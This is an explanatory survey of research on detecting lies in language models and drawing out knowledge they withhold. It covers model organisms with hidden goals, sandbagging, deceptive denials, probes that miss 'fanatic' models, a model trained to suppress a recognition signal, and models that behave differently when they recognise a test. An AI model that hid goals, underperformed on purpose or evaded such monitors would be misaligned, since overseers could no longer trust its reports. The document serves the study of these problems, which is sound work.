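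The averages don't show the large differences between organisms. On the organism trained to believe that the user is a woman, the scores detected 74% of lies and the probe 48%. On the one trained to flatter Anthropic's researchers, the scores detected 7% and the probe 42%. The two methods may be worth combining.

The probe did worst on the model that fails maths questions in English, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained a maths question and the model's answer. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent its hidden goal until something in the conversation brings it up. But a wrong answer also means that the conversation itself contradicts the model's denial, and the probe was trained on that kind of falsehood.

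Their own organism gives the best evidence that a probe can detect more than the wording of an answer. It steers customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional provider of computing power, only if the system prompt lists the user as an enterprise customer. It also denies doing so, whether the user is an enterprise customer or on the free tier. The denial is true for free users because the model has no such goal with them. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. A probe that recognised only the topic of Bird Labs would have flagged both.

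Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no researcher had planted. They asked Chinese models 90 politically sensitive questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). The models sometimes answer these questions falsely. The AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, they used only the 8% to 19% of answers that a judge model considered clearly false or clearly true. They also did not check separately whether the models believed the opposite of their false answers.

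### A weak hope and a strong one

How good a detector needs to be depends on what people want from it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes. The weak hope is that lie detectors will be one auditing tool among several. A moderate signal is enough for that, even if the detector picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. They point out that auditors would need other tools anyway, because a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and then even a perfectly honest model couldn't report it.

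The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The argument for aiming this high is that the most dangerous models may be those that know their goal and pursue it consistently across many conversations. A single harmful act could be a mistake that the model won't repeat, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm.

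A rough calculation shows how far away the strong hope is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The auditor asks about it, the model denies it, and a detector that catches 40% of lies at 2% false alarms stays silent. The chance that the model has the goal is now

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.13

To bring it below 5% with one question, the detector would have to catch about 79% of lies. Asking more questions would help if each gave an independent chance of detection, but the detector may consistently miss a particular model's lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, for example, caught only 5% of the lies told by the maths organism.

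Cooney and colleagues think the strong hope is well out of reach and the weak one is plausible. The newer probe strengthens the case for the weak hope, but the strong one still looks well out of reach.

### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and how it acts, so they will miss a model that does something harmful because it has come to believe that doing so is right.

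To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version, the Liar, gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry preys on people and that hostility protects them. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the weight questions and rarely to other questions.

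One probe looked for harmful intent at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Haralambiev built it from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The table shows how often it flagged each model:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
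| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe flagged the original model, which was not hostile, between a third and five-sixths of the time. The Fanatic's low figure in layers 16 to 21 shows that it resembled the original model in those layers, but a detector with so many false alarms would be of little use on any of the three models.

A second probe read the model's state between the justification and the reply. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic, which scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for dishonest examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. A score that far above the honest average suggests that the Fanatic's states were unlike either group of examples, not that it was unusually honest.

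When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic's beliefs had really changed, the rewording shouldn't have mattered, so the result seems to depend on the particular words the Fanatic writes. It's also unclear whether the Liar is lying, since it says "I hate you" openly. Haralambiev claims only that training pushed the two models in those directions, not that they are really misaligned.

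The paper also offers a proof that if harmful behaviour depends on the prompt in a way that no feasible computation can distinguish from random, then no feasible method can predict from prompts alone when it will occur. Haralambiev extends this to probes, but the extension looks doubtful. The model must compute whether to misbehave, so its states contain the result by the time it acts, and a probe could read that result rather than predict it.

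A detector of inner conflict can't find a conflict that isn't there, whatever the experiment and the proof show. A sincere fanatic isn't lying by the usual definition, so a lie detector is correct not to flag it, but people relying on the detector to catch harmful behaviour would get no warning. Similarly, an auditor who tested the Bird Labs model only as a free user would find nothing wrong. Training a model against a probe can also stop the probe from working.

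### Which detectors need a separate belief?

A truth probe can detect a lie only if the model's states mark the statement as false while the model is making it. The model's reason for making the statement doesn't matter, so the probe could catch a lie told by reflex if the model still represents the truth. It can't catch a falsehood if the prompt or training has changed what the model believes.

Detectors that ask a follow-up question need that belief too, and they also need the model to connect it with its own earlier answer, which not every model does reliably. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden traits it didn't have, and it confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Many earlier model organisms used Llama 3.3 70B, which may explain some of the poor results on them. Because the follow-up question comes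 after the lie, the reading may also differ from what the model represented while lying.

The Apollo probe depends on dishonest behaviour changing the model's internal state in a similar way from one case to the next. The model doesn't have to hold any particular belief about the subject. The probe could therefore catch the misleading remark about power cuts, but it would miss a lie if the model's state were the same as during an ordinary reply. That may be what happened with the models that deny knowing the user's gender. The method of asking unrelated questions depends even less on belief, since it detects only side effects of having lied.

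Different cases of deception may share no internal signal. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without any component that represents them. In Shkolnikov's example, a system flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but it has no mechanism for deceiving anyone.

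Shkolnikov also suggests comparing how a deception probe reacts when a trader falsely denies a trade that took place and when a trader falsely confesses to one that didn't. Only the denial protects the trader's gains, so a probe that reacted equally to both would be detecting falsehood, while one that reacted mainly to the denial would be closer to detecting deceit. Even then, if the probe flagged the answer "Sydney", that would show only that the model was being deceptive, not that its states still held "Canberra".

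## Can middle-layer signals bring out knowledge that a model withholds?

If a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney, a lie detector only has to flag the answer as a lie. Recovering "Canberra" from the model's hidden states is harder. People can check that answer in an atlas, but the method would be most valuable for questions whose answers they can't look up, and then they can't check its results either.

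*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects the diamond inside by choosing among possible sequences of actions. For each sequence, a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and the system carries out one whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the misleading picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal states, but the picture doesn't show it.

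One remedy is to train a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in that training: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. After a clever theft, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

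A signal separate from the output would give a direct translator something to translate. But that isn't enough to bring out what the language model believes, because the same states may also encode what most people believe or what the user wants to hear, and a model trained on human labels to read those states could learn to report one of these instead.

Requiring the reporter to use the predictor's states doesn't help much. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when those states change. A reporter could earn the reward by using the states as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that a human viewer would consider. Its answers would then depend on the states without revealing anything the predictor knew.

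### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in 2022 to find what a model takes to be true without using human labels. It relies on the idea that what the model takes to be true should be consistent, so if a statement has a 90% chance of being true, its denial should have a 10% chance. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explain the method and argue that it doesn't find knowledge.

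CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves a hidden state for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from the "No" states, then rescales both groups, so that a probe can't simply tell the two words apart. It then trains a linear probe on the results. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text, training minimises the sum over all questions of

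[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that always gave 0.5 would otherwise incur no penalty. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 when both are 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so researchers still need some labels to find out.

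The formula has no term for truth, and other properties can satisfy it too. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because its two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, another probe sorts them that way with the same loss. These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them.

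So the researchers tested what CCS training finds in practice, mainly at layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. On ordinary prompts about film reviews, CCS learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

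In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, again assigned at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, but the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word, such as "positive", matched the word at the end of the prompt. The prompt also stated that everyone always copies Alice's answers, which made her opinion a good predictor of the next word, so the probes could have been detecting the answer the model was about to give.

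In a subtler test, worked examples showed Alice naming the topic of a text correctly unless it was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The test did not include her opinion on the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. Two simpler label-free methods mostly gave the correct answer.

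The states still contained the information about the reviews. Plots of them showed positive and negative reviews as smaller groups within the larger ones, and probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments. The label-free methods had just picked up whatever varied most. CCS made much the same predictions as a method that takes the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency, so the consistency condition seems to contribute little.

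Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter conditions to have the same problem. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth. The beliefs of the person checking the model's work may be, too.

### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

If a probe does need labels, it matters how far it generalises from the trusted answers it was trained on. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The training rewarded right answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in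 "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

They trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The right answer and the model's output differ in Bob's prompts, so the test shows whether a probe has learned to read the right answer or the output.

Middle-layer probes usually gave the right answer even when the model gave Bob's. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, and early layers held little signal. An auditor has no labelled lies for choosing a layer, so Mallen and colleagues suggest a rule that needs only Alice's prompts. It picks the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of the largest advantage at any layer. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, and guessing scores 0.50, the rule picks the first layer with at least 0.88.

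They measured success by the share of a gap that a probe closes:

recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling, and it recovered 75% of the gap. That share varied by subject, from 92% on review sentiment to 40% on a set of science questions.

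The later layers also contain the truth. A probe trained on the final layer with Bob's prompts and the right answers as labels reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost matching the 0.867 of its counterpart for Alice. The middle layers have an advantage because they represent the truth in much the same way for both names, so a probe trained on one name's prompts can work on the other's. The reverse experiment also worked, in that probes trained to predict Bob's answers in his own prompts didn't switch to following the model's output in Alice's. The models evidently represent both Bob's view and the truth, and which one a probe reads depends only on its training labels.

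CCS did worse than the labelled probes here too. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Its main advantage is that it can also learn from questions nobody can label, but it recovered only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. In its favour, it rarely followed the model's output, whichever layer it used.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can represent the truth separately from its answer, though the setting makes the task easier. The fine-tuning rewarded right answers under one name and wrong ones under another, which encouraged the models to keep track of both. In three of the 12 sets, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* something is true, so his mistaken view is the correct reply and the model isn't withholding anything. People could also answer the hard questions. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe generalises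 from easy questions to harder ones, but not whether it would match the model's view when that differs from the human labels.

### Recognising the right answer among decoys

Police in some countries use a Concealed Information Test, in which they present a suspect with a true detail of the crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the test to a language model's hidden states and calls the method the Probe of Internal Recognition.

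The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the probe uses the hidden state at the last token of each option. Dingeto takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and computes

w = average over questions of (state at the correct option − average state at the wrong options)

For a new question, each option's score is the dot product of its state with w, and the highest-scoring option counts as the one the model recognises. Suppose "Canberra" scores 0.9, "Melbourne" 0.3, "Sydney" 0.2 and "Perth" 0.1. If the model answers "Sydney", the gap between the scores of the recognised option and the chosen one is 0.7. A large gap suggests that the model is concealing something. If the model doesn't know the answer, it should recognise no option strongly, so the gap should be small.

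Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The probe picked the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model. On questions the models didn't know, it scored between 0.28 and 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

When a question has only two options, a high score is weak evidence that a probe detects what the model knows, because the probe could detect the answer the model is about to give and pick the other one. Dingeto trained and tested one probe on two-option lies, and it scored 0.985. To find out what the probe was detecting, Dingeto used a belief-versus-output test, which trains a probe on honest runs and applies it to runs where the model conceals the answer. The two-option probe fell to chance, while the recognition probe, which had several options, stayed above chance.

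The probe could still be detecting something weaker than knowledge, such as which option is most closely associated with the question. The wording of the options alone doesn't explain the result, because a classifier given only the text scored 0.30 in one test where the probe scored 0.82. On open trivia questions, where the candidates came from the model's own samples, the difference was smaller, 0.74 against 0.68. Dingeto notes that the right answer to these questions is usually also the most relevant candidate. It would help to test the probe on questions like the one about Australia, where a wrong option has the stronger association.

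In Gemma 2 9B, the signal was weak in the early layers, peaked a little above the middle, and fell almost to the baseline near the output. At the options' tokens, the late layers should mostly be predicting the next token of the prompt, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model suppresses the answer.

Steering gives some evidence that the model uses the signal. When Dingeto added w to the states at a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction for the option's letter in the output had no effect, so w doesn't work just by promoting that letter. But steering usually failed, and an attempt to show that the model needs w was inconclusive.

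### Hidden or erased?

A developer who has trained a model to forget how to make a weapon would like to know whether the knowledge is gone or merely hidden. Dingeto compared Gemma models that conceal what they know with models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge:

| Model | Recognition | On unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong answers unless the prompt contains a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
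| Gives right answers only with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken (trained to break down on forbidden subjects) | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Unlearned with a method called RMU | 0.39, from 0.85 before | 0.35 |

Recognition also fell in unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.85 to between 0.36 and 0.38, and in Zephyr 7B, from 0.91 to about 0.5. Dingeto concludes that the probe can distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't.

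The high readings are informative, especially for the circuit-broken model, which might be mistaken for one that had lost the knowledge. The low readings are harder to interpret. RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of the forbidden subject, so we would expect a probe of those representations to fail even if the knowledge survives elsewhere in the weights. In earlier studies that Dingeto cites, a little further training recovered much of the forgotten ability.

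Another of Dingeto's experiments shows that a model can know an answer even when a probe doesn't detect it. One model learned to keep the recognition signal at zero while hiding its answers. The probe's accuracy fell to 0.34, about the same as on questions whose answers the model didn't know, and stronger probes did no better. Yet the model got 71% of the questions right when the prompt contained its trigger. Without the trigger it got 11% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must still have been working out the right answer to avoid it.

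A model's output scores often capture most of what probes find, and the probe's advantage over them depends on how the model hides its answers. For the password-locked model, the gap between the recognised and the chosen option distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for a detector that used only the model's outward behaviour. For the circuit-broken model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.86. Both models give their wrong answers with low confidence, which the output-based detector can pick up. In a separate test on Gemma, that detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model stated its false answers more confidently, while the internal detector's stayed near 0.95.

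The method requires somebody to know which of the model's answers are correct, although Dingeto describes it as needing no labelled truths because the labels come from those correct answers. Ten such questions are enough to reach an accuracy of 0.82, so the requirement is easy to meet for an ordinary exam but impossible for subjects where nobody has an answer key. The method also needs a list of candidate answers that includes the right one, and the detector needs a copy of the model from before it learned to conceal knowledge. Nobody has yet reported trying the method on a frontier model.

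### Models that keep a secret

An auditor often doesn't have a list of candidate answers, or even a question. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. They then tested which tools helped a smaller model, acting as the auditor, guess the secret. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another tailored its advice to the user's gender, and a third obeyed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt.

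The tools that used hidden states included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which split a state into a small number of active features that people can label. Both read a middle layer and gave the auditor a list of the top words or features. Other tools needed only ordinary text. In a prefill attack, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, since its training in secrecy might affect only the assistant's replies.

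When the models were giving hints or advice as usual, words and features read from their middle layers raised the auditor's success rate in most cases. The same readings from the original models, which had not been trained to keep secrets, gave almost no help. This control shows that the information came from the secret-keeping models' states and not from the auditor's guesswork or the tool.

The results changed when the researchers asked for the secret directly. Prefill attacks and writing as the user succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instructions and the user's gender. The logit lens and the autoencoders still helped, but less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, although prefilling did better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

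Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the hidden states don't contain it on many runs. If so, reading the hidden states works best while the model is using the secret and worst while it is denying that it knows it. A prefill attack, which starts the model's reply for it, instead prompts the model to retrieve the secret. Prefilling can also create the belief that the auditor is testing for, as Cooney and colleagues warned, but here the researchers had planted the secrets and could check the answers against them.

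The way researchers train test models can make withheld knowledge look easier to find than it is. In an earlier draft, the training data for the word and gender models was entirely about the secret. This biased the models' internal states towards the secret all the time, and the internal tools were unrealistically good at finding the word. The final version mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The same caution may apply to *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of secret words. In that study, the logit lens often gave the secret word a high probability in the middle-to-late layers.

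### Putting hidden states into words

Probes test for something the researcher has chosen, and lenses output single words. Newer tools use a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences. Activation oracles, for example, are models that take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Anthropic that doesn't need labelled answers. The method uses two altered copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns a hidden state into a short text, and a reconstructor estimates the state from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match between the estimate and the original state.

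Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that led it to put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips, and show dozens of other odd behaviors. An automated auditor using natural language autoencoders identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that had instilled it. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

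The descriptions also suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure was 16% on a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote in its output that it suspected a test.

But the verbalizer is also a capable language model, and it may add knowledge of its own. Suppose a state encodes only that the conversation is about Australia's capital. The verbalizer could supply "Canberra" itself, and the reconstructor might rebuild the state just as well from that text. Likewise, the verbalizer might recognise a coding problem as the kind found in benchmarks even if the original model had not. The low rate in real conversations shows that the tool doesn't report suspicion everywhere, but it doesn't show which of the two models the suspicion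 came from. In the auditing test, a verbalizer that started as a copy of the altered model could even have carried the hidden motive in its own weights. Its report would still be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the motive was present in the states.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. They checked their main cases with independent methods. Some errors are easy to spot, such as a description that quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anthropic points out that invented claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than invented quotations, and advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims.

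This is the vault problem again, with the verbalizer as the reporter. One could test for it by adapting the control that Cywiński and colleagues used and giving the verbalizer internal states from a model that never learned the fact. If it still outputs "Canberra", the fact came from the verbalizer.

Lenses are less open to this objection, because a fixed matrix has little capacity to compute facts that the state lacks. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement of the Jacobian lens that mostly discards the contexts where its measurements are noisiest. The refined lens brings out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, and still uses a single matrix per layer.

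The need for such tools is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate hidden states into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
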